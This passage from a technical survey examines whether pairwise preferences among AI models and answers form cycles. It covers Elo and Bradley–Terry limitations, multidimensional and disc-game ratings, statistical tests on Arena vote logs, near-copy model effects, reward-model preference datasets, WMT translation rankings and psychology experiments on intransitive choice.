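The same pattern can occur for reasons unrelated to attention. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) describe it for games in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. One player beats each of two others with probability γ, and the second player beats the third with probability δ. Comparing average win rates shows that Elo ranks the second player above the first whenever δ is greater than 3γ − 1. If γ is 0.60, this happens when δ is above 0.80.

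According to Tang and colleagues, strong stochastic transitivity rules out such reversals if the pairings are uniform, because under it the better of two options does at least as well as the other against every opponent. Weak stochastic transitivity is not enough, since an option can beat all the others by majority and still not rank first.

Some developers avoid the problem, perhaps unintentionally. Halpern and colleagues note that many take a majority vote among the raters for each pair and train on the result as if it were unanimous. The reward model then ranks answers by the number of majorities they win, which is known in voting theory as the *Copeland rule*. In Xing's example, this gives the right order, with two wins for A, one for B and none for C. For the four policies, it leaves A, B and C tied with two wins each. However, the rule counts a 51% majority as much as a 99% one.

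### Ratings with more than one number

If one number per policy cannot represent a cycle, an obvious remedy is to use more. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *multidimensional Elo*, which keeps the ordinary rating r and adds one or more pairs of numbers to capture the cyclic part. With one extra pair, x and y, the model is

log-odds of i over j = r(i) − r(j) + x(i)·y(j) − y(i)·x(j).

A player's x and y can be read as its position on a flat map. The last two terms depend on the angle between two players as seen from the centre of the map, and they change sign if the players swap places, as log-odds must. Placing policies A, B and C at equal spacing around a circle of radius 0.75 adds 0.484 to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. Combined with the scores from the Hodge decomposition, these terms reproduce all three win rates exactly.

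Balduzzi and colleagues tested multidimensional Elo on results among eight Go programs, seven of them versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. Three of the programs formed a cycle. A version that relied on a value network beat one that relied on a policy network in 70% of games, the policy version beat an older program called Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo predicted the wrong winner for two of these three pairs. Multidimensional Elo predicted all three winners correctly, with estimates of 72%, 98% and 55%. Over all eight programs, the total error (the square root of the summed squared errors) fell from 0.85 to 0.35. Some of that improvement is unsurprising, because multidimensional Elo uses 24 numbers, three per program, to describe only 28 pairs.

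Bertrand and colleagues drop the separate rating and give each player just two numbers, u and v:

log-odds of i over j = u(i)·v(j) − v(i)·u(j).

They call this a *disc game*. They prove that, apart from borderline cases, it either contains no cycles or has a single cycle running through all the players. When there are no cycles, it is possible to choose the numbers so that every v is positive, and the formula becomes

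log-odds of i over j = v(i)·v(j)·(u(i)/v(i) − u(j)/v(j)).

The ratio u/v is the player's strength, and v measures consistency, meaning how reliably the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. In Xing's example, strengths of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, with consistencies in the ratio 1:10:5, reproduce the log-odds exactly and put A first. Many other strengths in the same order fit just as well, so the model recovers the ranking but not the true strengths.

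More complicated tables need a sum of several disc games. At most one of these can be free of cycles, and Bertrand and colleagues base a ranking on that one. In *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, Vadori and Savani (2023) constructed tables without cycles for which this ranking is wrong. They also constructed a table without cycles for which every disc game in the sum is cyclic. Multidimensional Elo can also get the order wrong for a table without cycles. These failures occur because all these methods fit the sizes of the log-odds, whereas a ranking depends only on who beats whom.

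Vadori and Savani's remedy, *hyperbolic Elo*, compresses the margins until they are nearly equal, fits ordinary Elo ratings, and then reverses the compression. If there are no cycles or ties, enough compression guarantees the right order. This works for much the same reason as the Copeland rule, because when the margins are nearly equal, the average win rate is effectively a count of victories. The guarantee does not hold if the table contains a cycle.

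### Whether the extra numbers improve predictions

To test the disc model, Bertrand and colleagues took tables of results from many games, mostly between computer players, hid a fifth of the entries, and predicted them from the rest. On average, the disc model beat multidimensional Elo while using fewer numbers per player. The gains over ordinary Elo were largest in games with many cycles, such as simplified poker. In a table made from equal parts of an Elo game and a cyclic disc game, one disc hardly helped (a mean squared error of 0.034, against 0.036 for Elo), while two discs cut the error to 0.0025. In tables of pure noise, the disc model's extra numbers made predictions worse. They also did not improve predictions in Connect Four, and Bertrand and colleagues could not explain why.

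Records of human matches are harder to predict because most pairs of players never meet. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) develops a model for this situation. The model allows any table of log-odds but limits the table's overall complexity. Lee and Chen chose the limit by checking how well the model predicted a separate set of matches, and then compared the model with Bradley–Terry on matches held back from both models.

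| | StarCraft II | Men's professional tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Players in the training data | 1,958 | 723 |
| Pairs that had met | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Correct predictions, Lee and Chen's model | 76.6% | 65.2% |
| Correct predictions, Bradley–Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |

Players of the strategy video game StarCraft II choose among military units that are strong against some opponents and weak against others, so cycles are easy to imagine. Professional tennis players have fewer such choices, and Lee and Chen suggest that rivals would soon exploit any one-sided player. Their model lost little accuracy in tennis, where Bradley–Terry seems nearly right.

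They also report that 70% of all sets of three StarCraft players violate strong stochastic transitivity, which fails in many sets that contain no cycle. If one drew the log-odds of every pair independently at random, 75% of the sets would violate it, but only 25% would be majority cycles. The 70% also comes from the model's estimates, and about 98% of those estimates are for pairs who had never played each other.

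Tang and colleagues judged complicated ratings less favourably. They first tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight data sets, including chess, Go, tennis and about 1.5 million Arena votes, and rejected it for all eight. They then used several rating systems to predict each game from earlier games. The table gives the average penalty for four of the data sets. Lower is better, and always predicting an even chance scores 0.693. The last column gives the penalty for predictions based only on past results between the two players.

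| | Games per player | Elo | Several numbers per player | Past results of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

Elo, or a similar method that gives each player a single strength, predicted best in seven of the eight datasets. The exception was Hearthstone, a card game, where the "players" were 27 types of deck, each with thousands of games.

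Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting the penalty into two parts. The first is the error that would remain even with the best possible numbers, because the model is too simple. The second is the error added by learning those numbers from limited data. A more flexible model reduces the first and increases the second. For Elo, the second part is at most proportional to √(N/T) per game, where N is the number of players and T the number of games. This bound holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong or the players' skills change. In simulations, Elo predicted better than the flexible systems when each player had few games, but they could overtake it when each player had many.

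The two StarCraft results come from different kinds of test, which may explain why they seem to conflict. Lee and Chen compared two models that both ignore match dates. In the test by Tang and colleagues, Elo updated its ratings after every game, so it could track players as they improved or declined, and the more complicated model also had to learn from the games as they came in. Extra numbers can evidently help with StarCraft if the fitting method can handle sparse data.

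Accurate predictions do not determine which policy is best. Tang and colleagues found that systems with better predictions also tended to identify the winner of each pair correctly, but that is an average over all pairs, and a developer cares most about the few pairs among the top policies. For A, B and C, multidimensional Elo reproduces every win rate, but no ranking agrees with all of them. Ranking the policies by its first number gives B, A, C, the same order as Bradley–Terry, even though A beats B.

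## Human votes on whole models in public arenas

Arena's vote logs are among the largest public records of people comparing AI models, so they are a good place to look for cycles among policies. Finding a cycle in a log requires three models that have each been compared with the other two, with enough votes on each pair to determine which model voters prefer. The voters and prompts must also be similar across the three pairs.

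### What the logs contain

Arena publishes only some of its votes. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used a log of 1.8 million votes on 129 models, without the prompts or answers, from April 2023 to August 2024. They also used a release of 135,634 votes on 53 newer models, with both answers included, from April to July 2025. The larger log averages 218 votes per possible pair of models, but the votes are spread very unevenly. Fewer than a third of the 8,256 pairs have at least 50 votes, excluding ties.

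In the Arena data used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), each vote has a time, a language and a task category but no voter ID, and one person may have voted many times. Haghtalab and colleagues add that one conversation can produce several votes, since Arena often draws a new pair of models for each message. Because the logs don't identify voters and rarely contain more than one vote per prompt, they are of little use for tracing the source of a cycle.

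The choice of pairs is not random either. Arena draws each new pair with probabilities that depend on the votes so far, as *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes. Tang and colleagues found that strong models tend to meet other strong models, with a correlation of 0.37 between the two ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million votes on 243 models and estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data. They also found that Arena had retired 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. (Several of them work at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.)

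If an arena retires one model before adding another, voters never compare the two directly, so no set of three models that includes both can show a cycle.

If different pairs face different prompts, the votes can also form a cycle that no common set of prompts would produce. Suppose everybody ranks three models A, B, C from best to worst on programming, and in the reverse order on conversation. If every pair faced the same mix of prompts, the votes would give one of these orders or a tie. But if A meets B and B meets C mostly on programming, while A meets C mostly on conversation, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This may not be a large problem in practice, since Bakshi and colleagues' estimates hardly changed when they reweighted the votes between related models to match the prompts that unrelated models faced.

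### Counting the cycles in a log

The direct approach is to count the cycles in the observed majorities for each pair. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) did this in *Ranking Unraveled* for an older Arena log with 57 models and 244,978 votes, and found 393 cycles of three models. That is about 1.3% of the 29,260 possible sets of three, or somewhat more if some pairs never met. There would have been about 7,300 cycles if every majority were a coin flip, and about 2,600 if a large number of voters had each ranked the models at random.

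This count isn't adjusted for noise. Three equally good models form a cycle by chance a quarter of the time, so if one in nineteen sets of three consisted of models this close, chance alone would produce all 393 cycles. The same study found cycles in 19 of the 165 sets of three (12%) in a smaller collection of human comparisons covering 11 models. Noise would affect this collection more, because it had only about 52 votes per pair, compared with an average of about 150 in the Arena log.

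Daynauth and colleagues also ran a test that Kendall and Babington Smith published in 1940, and concluded that the inconsistencies in both data sets were statistically insignificant. However, the test's null hypothesis is that every majority is a coin flip. Rejecting it shows that the votes contain some order, but some of the 393 could still be real cycles.

The study's main figures on transitivity measure how often a ranking agrees with chains of head-to-head wins, not how common cycles are. Daynauth and colleagues took each chain in which one model beat a second and the second beat a third, and checked whether the final ranking kept the three in that order. Bradley–Terry kept 77% of the chains in the Arena log and Elo kept 68%. A cycle of three models contains three such chains, and a ranking can keep at most one of them. But even if Bradley–Terry had lost all three chains in each of the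 393 cycles, those would make up only about 4% of all chains, compared with the 23% it lost, assuming every pair of models met. Most of the losses must come from sets of three without a cycle, where the fitted order went against a head-to-head majority. That can happen when a pair has few votes, or when one model's large wins over weak opponents lift it above a model that beats it.

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner in an early Arena release, meaning that it beat every other model the study selected. But no complete ranking agreed with all the majorities, so some of the other models must have tied or formed a cycle. GPT-4 had few close rivals at the time, whereas the leading models of late 2026 are only a few points apart. A search of research papers found no count of majority cycles in the 2025 or 2026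 Arena releases, and no report on whether those releases have a Condorcet winner.

### Testing whether one score is enough

A test that uses the whole table of results can detect departures from the Bradley–Terry model that are too small to see in any set of three models. Xing ran such a test on a release of 57,477 votes on 64 models, after dropping the ties (31% of the votes) and keeping only pairs with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest group of models connected by such pairs had 32 models, 74 of the 496 possible pairs, and 15,001 votes. Fitting 32 scores uses 31 degrees of freedom, which left 43 for testing whether the 74 results fit the model.

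Xing then measured the cyclic part with the Hodge decomposition and found a share of 4.2%. To estimate how much noise alone would produce, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, simulated new votes from those scores 2,000 times, and decomposed each simulated table. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and exceeded 3.5% in one run in twenty, and the share in the real votes has a p-value of 0.008. A likelihood-ratio test on the same data gave a p-value of 0.007.

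If the test is right, the departure is real but small. The best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per vote, where a fair coin toss carries one bit. Xing's rough correction for noise reduces the loss to 0.0013 bits. For two evenly matched models, a loss of 0.0013 bits corresponds to a typical error of about two percentage points in the win rate. Errors of that size could create a majority cycle among nearly tied models but are unlikely to create one among models with clear gaps between them.

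The largest sum for any loop of three models was about three standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable given how many loops Xing examined. The evidence for a cyclic part therefore comes from the total over all loops, and it does not identify any three models that form a majority cycle. A table can have a cyclic part without containing a majority cycle, as in the earlier example with policies B, C and D.

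The result also depends on how one treats ties. It held up when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair to 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). But when Xing counted each tie as half a win for both sides, as Arena does, the p-value rose to 0.06, and it rose further when the analysis also included pairs with few votes. Xing suggests that ties mostly dilute the signal. That is plausible, but ties also carry information. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that standard models with a single setting for ties misjudged the number of ties on Arena by more than 10%, and that the models needed settings that varied with the pair.

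Xing's simulations also treat all votes as independent, although some visitors vote repeatedly. If repeat voting made the totals 30% more variable, the p-value from the likelihood-ratio test would rise to about 0.12. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes in the 2024 log were 71% more variable than a model with independent votes predicts, though the model's poor fit may explain some of the excess.

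Tang and colleagues tested whether the Bradley–Terry model fits Arena votes, and the result depended on the form of the test. They fitted extra numbers to half of the votes and checked whether these improved a Bradley–Terry fit to the other half. The test did not reject Bradley–Terry when the extra numbers were based on the models' ordinary ratings, but it did (p = 0.001) when they came from a disc game. A disc game can fit tables with or without cycles, so this rejection is ambiguous in the same way as Xing's result.

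Tang and colleagues also calculated how well each type of rating could have done on each data set with the best possible numbers, chosen in hindsight. By this measure, ratings that allow cycles had a clear advantage on other data sets with many games per player, but almost none on Arena. This suggests that these ratings failed to beat Elo on Arena because the votes contain little cyclic structure to learn, and not just because learning it takes too many votes.

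### Near-copies

In Xing's data, the sets of three with the largest loop sums involved closely related models, such as two versions of GPT-4. Xing attached no significance to this, but Bakshi and colleagues offer a reason to expect it. Two versions of one model behave alike in most ways, so voters judge them on the few points where they differ, and the better version wins more consistently. When unrelated models differ in overall quality by the same amount, they also differ in many ways that are matters of taste, so the better model wins less consistently. The economist Gérard Debreu made a similar point in 1960 with the example of two recordings of the same piece of music.

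To test this, Bakshi and colleagues classified every pair of models by their relationship before looking at any votes. They then fitted

log-odds of i over j = k × (s(i) − s(j)),

where the multiplier k is 1 for unrelated models and can take a different value for each kind of relationship. A value above 1 means that votes are more one-sided than the scores predict. With k at 1.37, for example, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%.

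| Relationship | Pairs, 2024 log | k, 2024 log (95% interval) | k, 2025 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.15 |
| Same company, different generation | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.17 |

One of these pairs is the large and small versions of Meta's Llama 3. The large version won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, while their results against the same other models implied it would win 60.3%. The 2025 estimates are less certain because that dataset is much smaller, but taken together they also differ from the Bradley–Terry model's predictions (p = 0.004).

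Arena collects extra votes on new models after launch, often against their predecessors, so the timing of the votes could have produced the effect. To check this, Bakshi and colleagues gave each model a separate score every week, and the multiplier for versions hardly changed, at 1.36. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. The treatment of ties mattered more. Ties make up 44% of votes between versions and 35% of votes between unrelated models, and counting them as half wins cuts the version multiplier to 1.19.

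One score per model therefore fails for near-copies, but this failure cannot cause a majority cycle. Multiplying a difference in scores by a positive number changes its size but not its sign, so the model with the higher score still wins every head-to-head majority. Suppose a new version scores 1, the old version 0.5 and an unrelated rival 0. If k is 1.37 for the two versions and 1 for the other pairs, the log-odds are 0.685 for new over old, 0.5 for old over rival and 1 for new over rival. The majorities rank the new version first, the old version second and the rival third. Yet the log-odds around the loop add up to 0.685 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.185 instead of zero, so the Hodge decomposition finds a cyclic part. Near-copies may therefore account for some of the excess that Xing measured. Ameli and colleagues also proposed a model that scales each difference in scores by an amount that depends on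 the pair, and it cannot reverse a majority either.

Correcting for near-copies changes the 2024 leaderboard very little. Models move by 2.2 Elo points on average, and none moves by more than 8. No two related models swap places. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, so the scores depend mostly on those votes.

Bakshi and colleagues also tested a statistical model that allows cycles, with four extra parameters per AI model, on votes left out of its training data. They measured prediction error in thousandths of a nat, a unit of information like the bit. Bradley–Terry with an allowance for ties had an error of about 1,050 per vote. The model with cycles reduced this error by at most 0.2 overall and increased it for pairs of AI models that had no votes in the training data. The researchers' own correction, which has six extra parameters in total, reduced the error by 0.96 on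 a random sample of the 2024 votes, mostly by predicting ties better.

These figures suggest that cycles play at most a small part in Arena's overall vote. They pool all prompts and users, however, so they do not rule out larger cycles on particular tasks or among particular groups.

The near-copy result matters to a developer deciding whether to replace an old version with a new one. In simulations, Bakshi and colleagues found that about 260 direct votes between the two versions are enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other models leave an error of 2.5 points however many the developer collects, because the error comes from assuming one score per model rather than from sampling.

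### Tests for and against transitivity

The statistical tests of Arena votes described so far reject either the assumption that majorities are coin flips or the assumption that the Bradley–Terry model holds. None of them tests the assumption that there are no cycles. A test of that assumption can easily miss a cycle when each pair has only a few hundred votes.

Suppose three models form a real cycle in which each beats the next 51% of the time, and each pair has 200 votes. A researcher who reports a cycle only if all three majorities are significant at the 5% level would find it less than 0.1% of the time. If each model beat the next 55% of the time, the researcher would find the cycle only about 7% of the time. A researcher with data like these will almost always fail to reject transitivity, whether or not it holds.

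Toyoda's likelihood-ratio test, published in September 2026, puts the burden of proof on the ranking instead. Suppose the votes put three models in the order A, B, C. A real cycle could lie behind this result in two ways. Either C actually beats A, or A does beat C but B actually beats A and C actually beats B. The test goes through the following steps:

1. Measure how strongly the votes between A and C count against the first possibility.
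2. Measure how strongly the votes on the other two pairs, taken together, count against the second.
3. Keep the smaller of the two numbers.
4. Repeat this for every set of three models, and keep the smallest number of all.
5. Accept that there is a ranking only if this number exceeds a threshold, which is 4.23 for a 5% error rate.

The test accepts a ranking only if it can rule out a cycle in every set of three models. Checking more sets therefore doesn't increase the risk of a false positive, although running many tests usually does. Toyoda proves that the same threshold works for any number of models. In 2,000 simulated runs with a real cycle and win rates of 60%, the test never accepted a ranking.

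This protection requires many votes when models are close. If A wins 55% of its votes against C, ruling out the first possibility alone takes about 420 votes on that pair. At 51%, it takes about 10,600. Two exactly equal models may still fit in a ranking as a tie, but the test will usually not accept a ranking with several such ties in a row.

Nobody can yet apply the test to an ordinary Arena log, because the test requires the same number of votes on every pair. Toyoda leaves uneven and incomplete data to future work. But Arena could collect suitable data by scheduling equal numbers of votes on every pair among a few leading models. Five models form ten pairs, so 10,600 votes on each pair would total 106,000, about 0.1% of the votes Arena had collected by mid-2026.

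## People comparing several answers to the same prompt

Reward models score different answers to the same prompt, but Arena's votes provide almost no evidence about cycles among such answers. No published study appears to report how often majority preferences form these cycles. The closest evidence comes from preference datasets that developers collected for training, contests between translation programs, and psychologists' experiments with gambles.

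### Data that would answer the question

A suitable study would collect at least three answers to each prompt and have raters compare every pair. It would need many raters, since a majority among three people is weak evidence about the public. The same raters would also have to judge some pairs more than once, to distinguish disagreement between raters from raters changing their minds.

The rate of cycles to expect by chance depends on whether the same raters judge every pair. With three equally good answers, the rate is 5.6% if the same three raters judge all the pairs and each has a consistent, random ranking. It rises to 25% if a separate panel judges each pair, because each result is then an independent coin flip.

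Establishing a cycle on one particular prompt takes many judgements. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time, and a researcher accepts a cycle only if all three majorities pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. With separate raters for each pair, the researcher needs about 240 raters per pair, or more than 700 judgements in total, to find the cycle four times out of five. A study of how common cycles are could use fewer raters on many more prompts and check whether cycles turn up more often than simulated noise would produce.

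Once every pair has a verdict, counting the cycles of three is easy. In a set of three without a cycle, exactly one answer beats both of the others. Among the four policies in the earlier example, A, B and C each beat two rivals, which accounts for three of the four sets of three. The remaining set is the cycle. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes a standard measure, the *coefficient of consistency*, which is 1 minus the number of such cycles divided by the largest number possible. For n answers, that maximum is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. Coin flips do not bring the coefficient down to zero:

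| Answers | Sets of three | Most cycles possible | Average with coin flips | Coefficient at that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 84 | 30 | 21 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 1,140 | 330 | 285 | 0.14 |

Counting cycles can also exaggerate a small inconsistency. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine somebody who prefers the larger of any two numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. Preferring 0 to 2 creates one cycle, while preferring 0 to 101 creates 100, although in both cases reversing that one judgement would restore a perfect ranking.

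### What the public datasets can show

Preferences can form a cycle only if people compare at least three pairs of answers to the same prompt. Many preference datasets have only one pair per prompt. MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, has about two, each judged by four people.

In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote their own prompts and scored up to four answers to each from 1 to 100. One person's scores always put the answers in order, perhaps with ties. Because people wrote their own prompts, usually only one person scored a given set of answers, so there is no majority preference among them.

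The Stanford Human Preferences dataset takes its preferences from the scores of comments on Reddit and, in its second version, Stack Exchange. As Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) explain in *LFQA-HP-1M*, it assumes that readers preferred comment A to comment B if A appeared later and still has the higher score. A cycle would require A to have a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A, which is impossible. The second version has about 4.8 million responses, and the number of cycles among them is zero by construction. (People wrote these comments, so they are not model outputs in any case.)

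Jahan and colleagues combined this dataset with Arena conversations and a smaller collection to get 1.3 million comparisons on 300,000 questions. They looked for cycles only in the verdicts of LLM judges. The cycle rate depends on which sets of answers are counted. If answer B beats both A and C, the comparison between A and C cannot create a cycle, so they treat the set as untestable. If every verdict were a coin flip, leaving out such sets would raise the rate from 25% to 33%.

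OpenAssistant is more promising. Volunteers wrote both the prompts and the replies, and several of them then ranked the replies to the same message. No single ranking contains a cycle, but the majority preferences across rankings can, as in Condorcet's example. The project merged the rankings with *ranked pairs*, a voting rule that accepts majorities from strongest to weakest and skips any that would complete a cycle. The merged rankings therefore contain no cycles even if the majority preferences did, so counting cycles would require the individual rankings.

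In Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, people pick the best of four answers, and some prompts have picks from many people. If more than half of them choose the same answer, it beats every other answer by majority. If no answer gets half, the picks don't show whether one answer beats all the others. The most popular answer would do so if everybody ranked it first or second. But the same picks would produce a cycle if the people who picked A rank the answers A, B, C, D, those who picked B rank them B, C, D, A, and so on. A majority (everyone except those who picked B) would then prefer A to B, and in the same way majorities would prefer B to C, C to D, and D to A.

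*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring how often these cycles occur. Liu, Guo and colleagues used Summarize from Feedback, an OpenAI dataset in which people compared two summaries of the same text. They sampled sets of five summaries and looked for cycles of any length. In the raw data, with 14,800 comparisons on roughly 2,350 texts, 1.6% of the sampled sets contained a cycle. If people had compared all ten pairs in each set and chosen by coin flip, 88% of the sets would have contained one. But the data average only 6.3 comparisons per text, so many potential cycles lack the comparison that would complete them.

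For a later experiment, the researchers flipped 10% of the choices at random, and the share of sets with a cycle rose from 1.6% to 12.4%. So there were enough comparisons for random errors to show up as cycles, and the original choices contained few such errors. People may still have made many mistakes that created no cycles. Mistakes are most likely between summaries of similar quality, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking doesn't create a cycle, whereas a random flip can create one by putting the worst summary above the best. The 1.6% also describes only the recorded choices, not how often a large panel's majorities would form a cycle.

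### An early case: machine translation

Researchers in machine translation had to deal with cyclic human judgements more than a decade ago. The yearly WMT campaigns, which began as a workshop on statistical machine translation, ranked translation systems by asking people to compare their outputs. In the early 2010s, a judge typically saw one source sentence with translations from five systems and ranked them, with ties allowed. Each ranking yielded ten pairwise comparisons between systems.

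The organisers initially scored each system by how often judges ranked it at least as high as a rival. In 2011 Ondřej Bojar and colleagues pointed out that this rewarded systems for ties, and that a system's score depended on which rivals it happened to appear with. In 2012 Adam Lopez extended their analysis to all the ranking tasks of the previous two years and proposed choosing the order that contradicts the pairwise results as little as possible. This gives a sensible answer even when the results contain cycles. Finding that order can take too long to be practical when there are many systems, but a computer could find it exactly for every case from the campaigns. Some of the resulting orders differed surprisingly from the published ones.

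In 2014 the campaigns instead adopted a method based on TrueSkill, a rating system Microsoft had developed for matching players in online games. Like Elo, it gives each competitor one estimated strength, so it cannot represent a cycle. Keisuke Sakaguchi, Matt Post and Benjamin Van Durme had compared such methods by how well they predicted judgements not used to fit them. Elo later did well on the same kind of test with Arena votes. A few years later the campaigns moved to scoring each translation separately, which ruled out cycles in a single judge's verdicts.

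The WMT work concerned cycles among systems, using results pooled over many sentences. Judges ranked five translations of the same sentence at a time, but few sentences had enough judges to establish which translations a majority preferred.

### Whether one person's preferences can form a cycle

All the datasets above either combine judgments from different people or assume that each person has a consistent order of preference. Psychologists have tested that assumption directly, partly because of the "money pump" argument, which *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) mentions. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap around the cycle and end up with the original option and less money.

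Tversky's 1969 experiment used five gambles. From the first to the last, the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Tversky displayed the chances as parts of a disc, which made those of neighbouring gambles hard to tell apart. He expected people to choose the bigger prize between neighbours but the better odds between the first gamble and the last. The rater in the earlier example, who ignores small differences in accuracy, shows the same pattern.

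Tversky selected eight students from 18 volunteers after a preliminary session. Each student judged each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other choices in between to stop them remembering their answers. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if a person chose it more than half the time, and concluded that people could have cyclic preferences. The experiment doesn't measure how common such preferences are, because the selection favoured students who seemed likely to show them.

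Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered these data along with more than 20 other studies. They pointed out that standard significance tests give the wrong threshold when the hypothesis consists of inequalities, such as "at least half the time". Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had shown in 1985 that with the correct threshold, only one of Tversky's violations was significant. Few of the hundreds of papers that cite Tversky mention this. Forced choices add to the problem, because a person who doesn't care which of two gambles they get will pick each about half the time, and with 20 trials per pair, that easily produces a cycle by accident.

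Their main objection would remain even with unlimited data. They describe an adviser who teaches in three buildings and always picks the meeting place nearest to that day's classroom. The adviser's ranking of the places is consistent on any given day, but over a term the adviser chooses place A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. This is Condorcet's paradox with days in place of voters.

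They therefore test instead whether a person's choices could come from some mixture of consistent rankings. For three options, the test is the same limit that applies to a group of consistent raters: the win rates around the loop, in either direction, cannot add up to more than 2. A second adviser who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90%, and C over A 30% exceeds the limit, with a sum of 2.1, even though these choices contain no majority cycle. The win rates of policies A, B and C do form a majority cycle, but their sum of 1.85 is within the limit.

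Of 107 datasets that pooled choices from different people, only 12 fell outside the limits, 4 of them significantly. About 5 significant violations would be expected by chance at the 5% level. Regenwetter and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the data on individuals, and argue that most apparent intransitivity is compatible with preferences that change over time but are consistent at each moment.

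"Compatible" is a weak claim here. Someone with a cyclic preference among three options who picked the option they liked less one time in three would have win rates of two thirds around the cycle, which add up to exactly 2 and pass the test. With three options, two thirds of all possible combinations of win rates satisfy the condition. The test is more demanding with five options, where there are 20 such inequalities. The statistical debate also continued after Iverson and Falmagne. A 2005 Bayesian analysis by Jay Myung, George Karabatsos and Iverson supported Tversky's conclusion, though Regenwetter and colleagues object that it left mixtures of rankings out of the comparison.

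The difference between a cyclic preference and a changing one is central for psychologists. It matters less for fitting a reward model, which cannot match a majority cycle whatever its source, but it does affect the remedy. If preferences change for a reason the developer can observe, such as the task the rater has in mind, adding that information to the prompt might remove the cycle.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking the consistency of people who evaluate generated text by looking for cycles in their preferences. This takes less extra annotation than asking them the same question twice, because ordinary annotation may already include three linked pairs (A and B, B and C, A and C). The check assumes that the annotator applies one fixed criterion, such as grammar. If the instruction is just to pick the better text, a cycle may only mean that the annotator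 judged different pairs by different standards.

### Inconsistent scores

People who rate AI outputs sometimes contradict themselves. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which the same person had rated two very similar items. The two scores differed by 15 or more points out of 100 in 136 of 683 cases (20%) in PRISM and in 240 of 673 cases (36%) in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is.

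Some of those gaps are reasonable, because the PluriHarms cases include pairs in which one prompt was more harmful. But in 17% of the 281 cases where both prompts meant the same thing, the scores were still more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0. In PRISM, another person scored the same stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

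These are repeated scores for essentially one option, so they don't form a cycle. Inconsistency doesn't imply a cycle either. If a rater's scores scatter in the same way around a stable average for each answer, the answer with the higher average still wins more often than it loses, however wide the scatter. A consistent rater can still produce a cycle, since someone who follows the rule about small differences in accuracy can give the same cyclic verdicts every time.

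Inconsistency can produce a lasting cycle if it comes from changing standards. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same answer differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to the person having no real opinion, as with the reply to "Hello", and 14 to opinions formed on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Such shifts could create a cycle if different pairs of answers brought different standards to mind. We can't tell from these scores whether that happens, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency and each case involves only one answer.

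The same study found that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. These raters tended to see less harm, so their ratings pushed the results in one direction. If excluding raters can reverse majorities on a yes-or-no question, it could plausibly also create or remove cycles among answers.

Researchers can find out where disagreement comes from by varying one thing at a time. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had annotators label the same data several times under different conditions to separate the effects of the examples, the choice of annotators and the form of the task. The same design, with three answers per prompt and a judgement on every pair, could help trace the source of a cycle.

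### Cyclic datasets that researchers constructed

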